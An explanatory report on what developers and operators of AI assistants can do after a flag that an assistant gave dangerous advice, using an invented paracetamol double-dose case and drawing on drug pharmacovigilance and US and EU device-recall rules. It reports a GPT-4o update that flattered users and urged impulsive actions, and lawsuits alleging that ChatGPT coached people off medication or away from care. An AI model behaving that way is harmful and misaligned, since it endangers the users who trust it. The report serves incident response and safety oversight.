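# What should happen after a deployed AI assistant gives one user dangerous advice

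## How does a dangerous answer reach a user, and what follows?

An AI assistant is a chatbot that the public can ask about almost anything. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT told user to ignore lethal condition* reports that hundreds of millions of people seek medical advice from chatbots each week. Some of the answers are wrong, and a few of those errors could injure or kill the person who asked.

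When somebody reports such an answer, the assistant's developer and operator, which may be the same organisation, have to decide what to do. The developer trains the underlying language model, and the operator offers the finished assistant to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, whereas the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered its visitors a chatbot, Tessa, built by others. A flag is any report that a particular answer was harmful, whether it comes from the user, a third party such as a relative or doctor, or an automatic monitor.

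### An invented case

A woman with a heavy cold has two remedies at home, capsules and a hot-drink powder. Both contain the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). She asks an assistant whether she can take the two together, and it tells her she can, at the full dose on each packet.

Each packet allows 1 g of paracetamol four times a day, so anyone who follows the answer takes 8 g in 24 hours, twice the recommended maximum. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, the British health service's guidance for patients, sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets, or 4 g, in 24 hours and warns against combining paracetamol with cold and flu remedies that also contain it. Neither product is dangerous for most adults at its stated dose, but the combined dose is, and a person looking at two different brand names may not realise that the doses need to be added together.

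### Where the fault can lie

The language model is only one part of what the woman is using. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components, such as a user interface or content filters. A dangerous answer can start in any of these components, or in the way they combine.

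A fault in the model itself comes from training, where the model may have learned something false about a medicine or picked up a bad habit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such habit. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. An assistant with that habit might well say yes to someone who plainly hopes to take both remedies.

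The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the software places ahead of every conversation. One line in it can change the answers every user gets. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Together with other changes to the prompt, the line made Claude worse at programming, and the company removed it four days later. A similar instruction could lead an assistant to leave out of a medical answer the warning to check the ingredients.

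Filters are separate programs that check questions or answers and block any they classify as harmful. They typically fail by missing harmful content. For example, a filter that checks for talk of suicide may pass a dangerous answer about cold remedies because its wording is friendly and unalarming.

Many assistants also search the web or a database and add the passages they find to the model's input, and these passages can change how often the model gives a dangerous answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in six set-ups. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to clinical harm. With no documents, the models picked one of those options 12.0% of the time. A short, correct explanation written by clinicians cut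 the rate to 2.6%, and adding one distracting sentence to that explanation raised it to 3.5%. Passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, lowered it only to 9.6%. The set-up accounted for 45% of the variation in this error rate, and the model family for 8%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote their explanations, so 2.6% is not a realistic target for a real product, and a multiple-choice test is quite different from a conversation with a patient. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the model is at fault when an assistant gives dangerous advice.

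Memory can make a fault specific to one user. Some assistants store details from past chats and supply them to the model later, so the model can receive different input from two people who type the same words. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery of April 2025 worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the paracetamol answer depended on something the woman had written weeks before, other users might never receive it.

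The ordinary software that connects these parts can fail too. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic's tests had missed this fault and two others. InfoQ (2026) explained that staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a small drop in quality.

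### Why the same question gets different answers

The woman could ask again and get a safe answer, even if every component stayed the same. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software usually picks one fragment at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. If an answer happens to open with "yes", the rest tends to explain why yes is right.

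In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much ChatGPT's answers to the same health question vary. They asked it each of 50 questions from real patients three times, each time in a new chat with no memory or connected records, and compared the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that the answers introduced. With GPT-5.3, the default model at the time, about a third of these items in any pair of answers appeared in only one of them. The level of care that the answers mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, varied to a similar degree. Much of this variation is harmless, since two different answers can both be sound.

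An assistant can answer similar questions differently, and sometimes the difference is harmful. Bean and colleagues, who tested models from 2024, found two users who had described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Newer models still give inconsistent answers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of questions about computer security, found that two runs of Claude 4.7 contradicted each other on what a secure web connection guarantees, though both answers had scored highly for quality.

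A safe answer when someone re-enters a flagged question therefore proves little. It proves even less if the person checking uses the API, the channel that lets programmers query a model directly, because the operator's instructions, memory and safeguards may be missing there. Pu and colleagues found that with GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more details in 76% of runs, compared with 54% for the API. With GPT-5.4, the API asked more often. The medical content differed less between the two channels than the style did, but a follow-up question such as "which two remedies?" could reveal that both contain the same ingredient.

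So a single flag is compatible with very different situations. Suppose that 50,000 people ask about combining cold remedies over a winter. If the dangerous answer comes up by bad luck once in 5,000 times, ten of them will see it. If a line in the system prompt produces it every time, all 50,000 will. The number of users or conversations in which the same fault could have appeared is the exposure, and the first complaint looks the same whether the true number harmed is small or large. (Estimating how often a fault recurs takes many repeated runs and some statistics.)

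A dangerous answer may have a systematic cause. In the radiology experiment, dangerous errors clustered on certain questions. When the models had no documents to draw on, between 53% and 97% of them chose a high-risk wrong option on the 15 worst questions. Those questions made up 7.5% of the test but, by simple arithmetic, produced at least a third of all its high-risk errors. Operators can also mistake a fault for chance. When users complained about Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, the trouble at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

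### Answer, action and injury

A chatbot harms someone in three steps: it gives a harmful answer, the user acts on it, and an injury results. A user may ignore a harmful answer, or act on it without being injured.

Users judge a chatbot's answer before they act on it. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, most of them with a chatbot's help. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but across the three chatbots tested, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. People dropped good suggestions and presumably drop bad ones too, and the researchers saw some users steer a conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. It is uncertain how far this applies to real illness, because nobody in the experiment was actually ill or frightened.

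Whether following the answer causes injury depends on the person's body, the dose and the time over which they take it. If the woman with the cold takes both remedies once and then reads the packets, she will probably be fine. The NHS considers one extra dose unlikely to cause problems, though it tells anyone who has exceeded the amount on the packet to get advice from its 111 helpline. If she follows the answer for a whole day, the risk depends on her weight. A medicines leaflet from OUH, an Oxford hospital trust, describes poisoning as rare at 75 to 150 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight in 24 hours and treats anything above 150 mg as a risk of serious toxicity. Eight grams is 114 mg per kilogram for a person of 70 kg, which is within the range where poisoning is rare, but 160 mg per kilogram for a person of 50 kg, which is above it. Heavy drinking or poor nutrition may raise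 the risk further.

Doctors give only some of these patients the antidote, acetylcysteine. Under the Glasgow hospitals' protocol, the decision depends on blood tests taken at least four hours after the last dose if the patient took too much by accident and has no visible signs of liver damage (Llano, 2026, *Adult Paracetamol Overdose Protocol and Shortened N-acetylcysteine (NAC) Administration Chart*). *Paracetamol Overdose*, a Ministry of Defence guideline for military medics who lack the full range of blood tests, is more cautious. It calls for the antidote once an accidental overdose exceeds the licensed daily dose and reaches 75 mg per kilogram in 24 hours. Both people in the calculation above would need it under that rule.

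The antidote is virtually 100% effective at preventing liver damage when given within eight hours of an overdose, but its effect then falls substantially, according to a notice from the UK medicines regulator, *Intravenous N-acetylcysteine (NAC) for paracetamol overdose* (2017). The clearer signs of liver damage, such as jaundice and confusion, appear only after 12 to 36 hours, according to the military guideline. A patient can therefore feel little worse than she did with the cold for the whole period in which treatment works best. Someone who takes too much in several doses over a day has no clear point from which to count the eight hours, which is a reason to seek help at once rather than work out how long is left.

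Lawsuits tend to present the three events as one story. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a family that is suing OpenAI over a woman's death. The family alleges that she stopped taking her epilepsy medication after ChatGPT coached her to. Testing that claim would require finding out what ChatGPT told her, whether she changed her dose because of it, and whether the change killed her. The second event can also be a failure to act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care weeks before he had a near-fatal blood clot in the lung.

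Someone can flag the answer at any point along this chain. The woman's sister might flag it before the first double dose, or hospital staff might flag it after the woman has been injured.

### The decisions that follow a flag

Whoever sends the flag, the operator then faces a series of decisions:

1. Receive it. The report has to reach somebody who can act on it, preferably with the conversation attached.
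2. Grade it. This first grading, or triage, sets how fast the flag travels and how high up the organisation it goes.
3. Warn the user, and perhaps others who got the same answer.
4. Fix the fault, in whichever component it lies.
5. Restrict or withdraw the assistant if a fix will take too long or may not work. A restriction switches off one topic, one function or one group of users; a withdrawal takes the whole assistant out of use.
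6. Report to the authorities, where the law requires it or the danger justifies it.
7. Check that the fix has held.

The warning comes before the repair to the system prompt because the woman already has her answer, and the repair protects only people who ask later.

In practice the steps overlap, and an operator may have to act before it knows the cause. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-4o update was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was still investigating the cause after the rollback was complete.

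## How do drug safety systems treat a single report?

When an operator receives its first flag, it has one account of harm, no proof of the cause, and little idea how many other people are at risk. Medicines regulators face this situation constantly and have written rules for it. They call the work pharmacovigilance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025) includes the World Health Organization's definition, which covers any problem related to a medicine, including adverse effects. In the EU, national regulators and the companies that hold the licences share the work, and the Agency coordinates it. Since 2012, EU law has also provided for patients to report suspected reactions themselves.

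### From a phone call to a case report

In an invented case, a man of 58 starts a new tablet for arthritis. Three weeks later his skin turns yellow, and he spends two nights in hospital, where blood tests show liver injury. His doctor stops the tablet and he recovers within a month. His daughter, who lives with him, rings the manufacturer's helpline and describes what happened but doesn't say she blames the tablet.

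Her call can become an individual case safety report, a structured record of one suspected harm to one patient. The rules for these reports come from an international standard, published for Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) and in effect in the EU since 18 March 2026. A report needs at least four things:

- an adverse event, or one of a few other observations such as an overdose
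- a medicine that may be responsible
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous as long as the company knows there is one. A social media username alone is not enough, and neither is a statement that "twenty patients" had jaundice, until the company can tie the event to a particular patient. If one of the four elements is missing, the company has to try to obtain it.

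The daughter doesn't have to show that the tablet caused the jaundice, or even suggest it. Under the guideline, an event that someone reports unprompted counts as a suspected reaction even if its relationship to the drug is unknown or unstated. Companies treat cases they learn about from newspapers or lawsuits the same way. The system therefore accepts reports on very little evidence and leaves the question of cause until more is available.

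How quickly a report is passed on depends on whether the reaction is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. It counts as life-threatening only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time, not if a more severe form might have killed them. Other important events can also count as serious if medical judgement supports it, such as an allergic attack that needs intensive emergency treatment but no hospital admission. The man's case is serious because he spent two nights in hospital.

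A reaction is unexpected if the product's label doesn't list it, or if the case differs from the label's description in nature, severity or specificity. For example, if the arthritis tablet's label mentions only slightly abnormal liver tests, jaundice is unexpected because it is much more severe. A death is unexpected unless the label warns that the reaction can be fatal, and a company in doubt must treat the reaction as unexpected.

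A company must report cases that are both serious and unexpected to the regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after "day zero". Day zero is the day when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has the four minimum facts. If an outside call centre running the helpline takes the daughter's call on 2 March, the deadline is 17 March, even if the call centre takes a week to pass the message on. New medical information sets a new deadline for a follow-up report. For less urgent cases, regional rules set the timing.

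Meanwhile the company's safety staff, who work under a designated qualified person, try to find the missing information. They keep the daughter's own wording, ask about other illnesses and medicines, and look for test results. They also search for duplicates, since the hospital doctor may have reported the same case and one patient can be mistaken for two.

Mistakes that injure nobody get less attention in this system. If the woman with the cold took 8 g of paracetamol in a day, felt fine and told the manufacturer, the company would record an overdose and ask for details. It would send the regulator a case report only where regional rules required one. The suspect product on the form would be paracetamol, and the chatbot would probably appear only in the narrative, the written account of what happened.

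### Looking for a pattern

The man's report goes into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. There it may contribute to a signal, which is information suggesting a new risk, or a new aspect of a known one, that is likely enough to be worth checking. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes the steps from detecting a signal to making a decision about it.

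To detect problems, staff read individual reports, run statistics, or do both. A common statistic compares proportions. If jaundice makes up 4% of all reports about the arthritis tablet and 1% of reports about other medicines, the ratio is four, which is a reason to look closer. Staff can calculate this ratio from the reports alone, without knowing how many people take the tablet. But the ratio also changes when people become more or less inclined to report something else.

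The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* explains that regulators keep a list of "designated medical events", conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Reports of these conditions get attention even when there are too few to stand out statistically.

Next comes validation, where reviewers decide whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They check whether the reaction is already on the label or has come up in an earlier review. They then weigh the strength of the evidence:

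- how many cases remain once they have removed the duplicates, and how many people took the medicine
- how many cases have plausible timing, recovery after stopping the drug, and no other likely cause
- whether the cases resemble each other, for example in the delay before symptoms
- whether larger doses bring more or worse reactions
- whether a biological mechanism could explain the reaction

They also consider how severe and reversible the harm is, and whether it affects vulnerable people such as children or pregnant women. The module sets no minimum number of cases.

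A validated signal then needs confirmation, which means that within 30 days a national regulator or a designated member of the Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee decides whether the whole committee should examine it. Confirmation doesn't mean that the medicine caused the harm. A signal can also go unconfirmed for mundane reasons, such as another procedure already dealing with the question.

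Until August 2025, companies had to send some of their own signals into this process on a separate form, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026). They must now use EudraVigilance alongside their other sources, assess what they find, and act through label updates and periodic safety reports.

Reviewers set priorities throughout the process. They ask how severe and preventable the reaction is, how many patients take the medicine, and what would happen to them if they stopped. A rare liver injury weighs more heavily against a drug that relieves sore knees than against the only treatment for a fatal disease. If a risk seems urgent, regulators can take protective measures before finishing the formal assessment.

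During the assessment, companies normally have two months to supply more data, and the committee has another two months to evaluate it. Including up to 30 days for confirmation, the process takes about five months if one round is enough, not counting any wait for the next meeting. The committee's work is mostly routine. At its meeting in late October 2026, it began reviewing Deanxit, a medicine for depression and anxiety, and considered a signal about immunoglobulin medicines, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026).

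### The urgent route

Five months is too long for some dangers, so section IX.C.2 of the module gives companies a faster route for an "emerging safety issue". This is a problem that may change the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks so much that regulators need to act and warn people promptly. Examples include an unexpected rise in deaths during a study and reports serious enough that the medicine might be withdrawn.

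The company must notify the Agency and the regulators of the countries concerned in writing as soon as possible, and within three working days of establishing that the issue meets the definition. A single case can meet it, and the company then sends the ordinary case report as well. The man's jaundice probably wouldn't qualify because he recovered quickly, but a death from liver failure in an otherwise healthy person taking the same tablet might.

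A weakness of this deadline is that the three days start only when the company has decided that the issue is an emergency, and the section sets no limit on how long that decision can take. The European Medicines Agency also asks companies to keep less urgent matters out of the channel so that it doesn't get overloaded. That is sensible, but a hesitant company could use it to justify waiting.

### Judging cause in one patient

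Assessors sometimes want to know how likely it is that the drug harmed this particular patient. One widely used tool is the Naranjo scale, a ten-item questionnaire. Ott, Nagamany and colleagues (2023) applied it in *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* to 24 people who had developed herpes-related inflammation inside the eye within six weeks of vaccination. The table shows their scores next to a score for the man with jaundice, which assumes that tests ruled out viral hepatitis and gallstones. An unknown answer scores zero.

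| Question | Yes | No | Man with jaundice | Patients of Ott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping the drug or giving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
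| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the drug reach toxic levels in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | **2** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". The man's case is "probable" and the eye cases are "possible". If his doctors had found a hepatitis virus, his score on the question about other causes would have been three points lower, making his case "possible" too. The score depends heavily on how thoroughly somebody investigated the patient.

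The other common method, from the WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala, uses categories instead of points. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* (Puliyel and Naik, 2018) reprints them. A reaction is "certain" only if it is a specific, recognised disorder that no disease or other drug can explain, and if restarting the drug gave a satisfactory result when the assessors needed that test. A "probable" reaction has reasonable timing, is unlikely to have another cause, and eases in a clinically reasonable way when the patient stops the drug. A "possible" reaction also has reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could explain it. An "unlikely" reaction has poor timing and other plausible explanations. Two further categories hold cases that await more data and cases that nobody can judge.

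Stopping a drug to see whether the patient improves is called dechallenge. Improvement is fairly weak evidence that the drug caused the illness, because many illnesses get better anyway. Restarting the drug is called rechallenge. If the reaction returns, the evidence is much stronger, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. If the man had taken the tablet again and turned yellow again, his Naranjo score would have risen to 8. That is still only "probable", partly because nobody had established the reaction before. The Uppsala categories might allow "certain" for the same case.

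Giving the drug again would be reckless, though, because a second liver injury could be worse than the first. If the patient has died, rechallenge is impossible, and Puliyel and Naik point out that assessors can then rarely be certain of the cause. Evidence in individual cases is therefore often weakest for the most serious harms, and a system that waited for certainty would take longest to act on deaths.

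### What regulators can do

Regulators have many options between doing nothing and banning a medicine. The following list combines those in the module with the ones that Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, describe, roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Continue routine monitoring.
2. Ask the company for more data or a new study.
3. Add the reaction to the label as a possible side effect.
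4. Add a warning or precaution; in the US, this can be a prominent boxed warning.
5. Require further protective measures, such as educational material or letters to doctors.
6. Add a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients, or impose another urgent restriction.
7. Suspend or revoke the licence.

Regulators can combine these steps or take them in sequence. Companies can make many of the changes themselves, and some withdraw a drug before a regulator forces them to. Authorities can choose different steps for the same danger. When troglitazone caused deaths from liver damage, it left the British market, while the US at first kept it and changed the label to require more liver tests.

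### What past withdrawals show

Two studies give some idea of how much individual reports contribute to drug withdrawals. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records and the medical literature for prescription medicines withdrawn because of adverse reactions. The best evidence available before the first withdrawal was case reports for 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), randomised trials for 27 and systematic reviews for six.

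So regulators and companies have often acted without waiting for a formal study. The grade of evidence behind the 71% figure covers case series and case-control studies as well as case reports, so we can't conclude that one report was enough in 71% of cases. The sample also includes only withdrawn drugs and leaves out reports that were false alarms, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often a case report is right. Most reports are never confirmed or ruled out. The 2015 study cites a check on 63 suspected reactions described in five medical journals in 1997, which found that 52 had never received a detailed follow-up.

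Reliance on case reports has also fallen. Among withdrawn drugs, they were the evidence for withdrawal for 85% of those launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s, and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008. The last figure represents only nine of 26 drugs, so it is imprecise, but the share fell with each decade.

Withdrawals have been slow. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Part of that improvement may be an artefact of the sample, which could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within a few years. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that when a reaction was reported sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow the report any faster.

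Even reported deaths did not always lead to quick withdrawal. The 2015 study covered 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal, and case reports were the evidence for 83% of them. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 15% in the second year, and 47% after more than two years. The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal did not consistently shorten over six decades.

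In one extreme case, the first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

Some of this delay was probably reasonable, because the first report, which stands out in hindsight, may have been one ambiguous case among thousands at the time. The studies also measure time to withdrawal, so a regulator that added a strong warning within months would still appear slow. Almost all the withdrawals predate the EU's present system, which began in July 2012, so they are weak evidence about the procedure described above.

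Still, the lack of progress after deaths is hard to explain away. Reports began to arrive sooner after a drug's launch, but decisions did not follow them any faster. One report can start the process and occasionally trigger an emergency notification within days, but for many drugs the decision took years, and a better reporting button would not have shortened that delay much.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

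Many reactions never reach the system. Onakpoya and colleagues cite evidence that doctors report selectively and seldom report even the reactions that put patients in hospital. Some don't know how to use the reporting scheme, and others forget. But after a news story or lawsuit about a reaction, reports of it tend to increase, whether or not the reaction itself has become more common.

The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of injuries. To estimate how common a reaction is, investigators have to divide the number of reports by the share of cases that get reported, then by the number of people who took the drug. Suppose 100,000 people take the arthritis tablet and ten report jaundice. If half of all cases are reported, there were 20 cases, or 2 per 10,000 users. If only 5% are reported, there were 200, or 20 per 10,000. Ten reports are consistent with either rate, and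 the number of users is often uncertain too.

Even a correct count means little without a comparison. The University Hospital of Bern, one of the five centres in the study by Ott and colleagues, saw 80 cases of herpes-related eye inflammation in 2019, before the pandemic, and 80 again in 2021, when vaccination was well under way in Switzerland. So 24 cases, each with a "possible" score and plausible timing, turned out to be compatible with no increase. This doesn't clear the vaccines, because one hospital could easily miss a small increase, and the study cites Israeli data showing a higher risk of shingles after vaccination.

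### The same substance in every box

Much of this system would suit almost any product. A chatbot operator could adopt the low threshold for accepting a report, the definition of serious harm, the deadline that runs from when a contractor hears of a case, and the route for urgent cases. Other parts work only because every tablet contains the same substance.

Pooling is the most important of these. A signal usually covers every medicine with the same active substance, so a case in Portugal and another in Finland a year later count as two observations of that substance. Two flags about the same AI assistant may not be observations of the same system, because the operator could have changed the system prompt in between and each user might have different details stored in memory.

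Rechallenge also depends on the drug being the same each time. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is asking the question again, but one safe answer proves much less than a symptom-free second course of tablets. However, a tester can repeat the question hundreds of times without hurting anyone, which a doctor can't do with a drug that damages the liver.

Reactions can be sorted into expected and unexpected only if the label stays accurate. A drug's label can be built up over decades, but a list of an assistant's known faults could be out of date after the next update. Updates also complicate counting users. An operator that keeps conversation logs may have a better record of use than any drug company, but it has to work out which conversations ran on a version with the same fault.

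Drug regulators handle defective batches separately from side effects. When a batch is contaminated or has the wrong strength, the company reports a quality defect, and the European Medicines Agency tells companies not to report such defects through the channel for emerging safety issues. A dangerous answer introduced by an update to an AI assistant is more like a bad batch than a side effect. The urgent task is to find out which version has the fault and who received it.

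## How are faulty medical devices corrected or recalled?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to run a documented quality system. The *Quality Management System Regulation*, available in eCFR, the government's online text of federal rules, defines "batch or lot" to cover devices that share a software version. When an update introduces a fault, the manufacturer therefore has an established procedure for finding the affected users and repairing or retrieving the product.

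A recalled device often stays where it is. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* distinguishes a removal, which moves the device to another location, from a correction, which doesn't. A correction can involve repairing, modifying, relabeling or inspecting the device, or monitoring the patients who have it. Either counts as a recall if the FDA believes the product violates the law and would take legal action over it.

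### From a complaint to a report

In an invented case, the screen of a hospital infusion pump freezes and the pump stops delivering a drug. A nurse notices within a minute and fetches another pump. The patient is fine, and the hospital complains to the manufacturer.

The manufacturer must evaluate any complaint that a device may not meet its specifications. If it has already investigated a similar complaint, it can skip a new investigation, but it must record why. For complaints it investigates or has to report, eCFR's *Control of records* requires a file that includes the device's identification code, the details of the complaint, any corrective action and any reply to the person who complained, though the rule doesn't require a reply. The current version of the rule, which builds on the international quality standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026, according to the FDA.

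Next the manufacturer decides whether to tell the FDA. Under part 803 of the device rules, it must report within 30 calendar days of learning, from any source, that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). So the frozen pump is reportable even though nobody was hurt. By contrast, a drug company that hears of a harmless overdose often only has to record it.

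The deadline drops to five working days if a reportable event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer may discover the need for action from a trend rather than a single case, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*. For example, reports of frozen screens from 40 hospitals in a month can start the five-day period even if each hospital caught the problem in time.

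A separate reporting rule, part 806, applies to repairing the pumps. A manufacturer that starts a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health must report it within ten working days, unless it has already sent the information in a part 803 report. According to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, the report covers the events behind the action, any injuries, the number of devices, everyone who received them and copies of what the manufacturer told them. Filing the report is not an admission that the device hurt anyone. Updates that only improve performance are exempt from reporting, but the manufacturer must still keep records of corrections it doesn't report.

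The EU's deadlines are mostly shorter. They come from the Medical Device Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017).

| What has happened | US deadline | EU deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Another reportable serious incident | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
| A serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if it calls for remedial action | 2 days |
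| A correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days after starting it | Before starting it, except in urgent cases |

The EU's deadlines for reporting an incident start on the day the manufacturer becomes aware of it. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the same deadline, but can send an incomplete report first. The urgent route for medicines allows more delay. The EU device regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could make the device's risks unacceptable.

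The deadlines in the table apply for now, but some may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reporting limit of 30 days instead of 15 for serious incidents that involve no public health threat, death or serious deterioration in health, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

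### Grading the hazard

To grade a recall, the FDA carries out a health hazard evaluation, a medical assessment of the faulty product. The regulation behind it, 21 CFR 7.41, has six factors:

- whether the product has already caused disease or injuries
- whether any existing conditions could make a hazardous situation more likely
- how the hazard affects different groups, such as children or surgical patients, and especially those at greatest risk
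- how serious the hazard is for them
- how likely it is to occur
- what its immediate and long-term consequences would be

The FDA then assigns the recall a class. Class I is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, and for those with only a remote chance of causing serious harm, so it can include a fault that could kill if the chance is small enough. Class III is for products that aren't likely to harm anyone.

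GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example of each recall class. Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart were Class I. Replacement joints packed in defective bags were Class II; the joints could wear out early and require further surgery. A breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packaging was Class III. Of the 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 9% were Class I, 88% Class II and 3% Class III.

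Manufacturers don't have to wait for this grade before acting. They start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA expects them to proceed with the repair while it reviews their plan.

### Checking that the recall reached people

The plan, or recall strategy, sets out how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how the company will check that the recall is working. In these effectiveness checks, the company asks people and firms that received the product whether they got the recall notice and acted on it. It contacts all of them at Level A, more than 10% but not all at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D, and none at Level E.

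The FDA also asks the company for status reports, generally every two to four weeks, on how many recipients have been told, have replied, and have corrected or returned the product. It closes the recall once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts.

### An app that drained insulin pumps

Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2, an insulin pump that users can monitor and partly control through a phone app called t:connect. On 12 February 2024 the company released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that the app could crash and the phone would relaunch it, in a cycle that repeated intermittently. The extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery and shut the pump down early. A user who stops getting insulin can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

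Tandem began the recall on 18 March, five weeks after the release. It covered 85,863 devices in the US. On 26 March the company wrote to all affected customers, asking them to install version 2.7.1 or later and to confirm that they had received the notice. In the meantime, customers were to keep using the pump, watch its battery and carry backup supplies. The recall was a correction, which makes sense because taking the pumps away could itself have left people without insulin.

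On the day of the letter, Tandem knew of one injury that had needed medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. By 15 April the FDA had counted 224 reported injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths. The increase may not mean that the fault was getting worse, because the letter gave users a reason to connect a dead battery with the app, and the two counts may define an injury differently. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported a total of 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospital admissions. This is lower than the April figure, presumably because it excludes reports that the company couldn't confirm.

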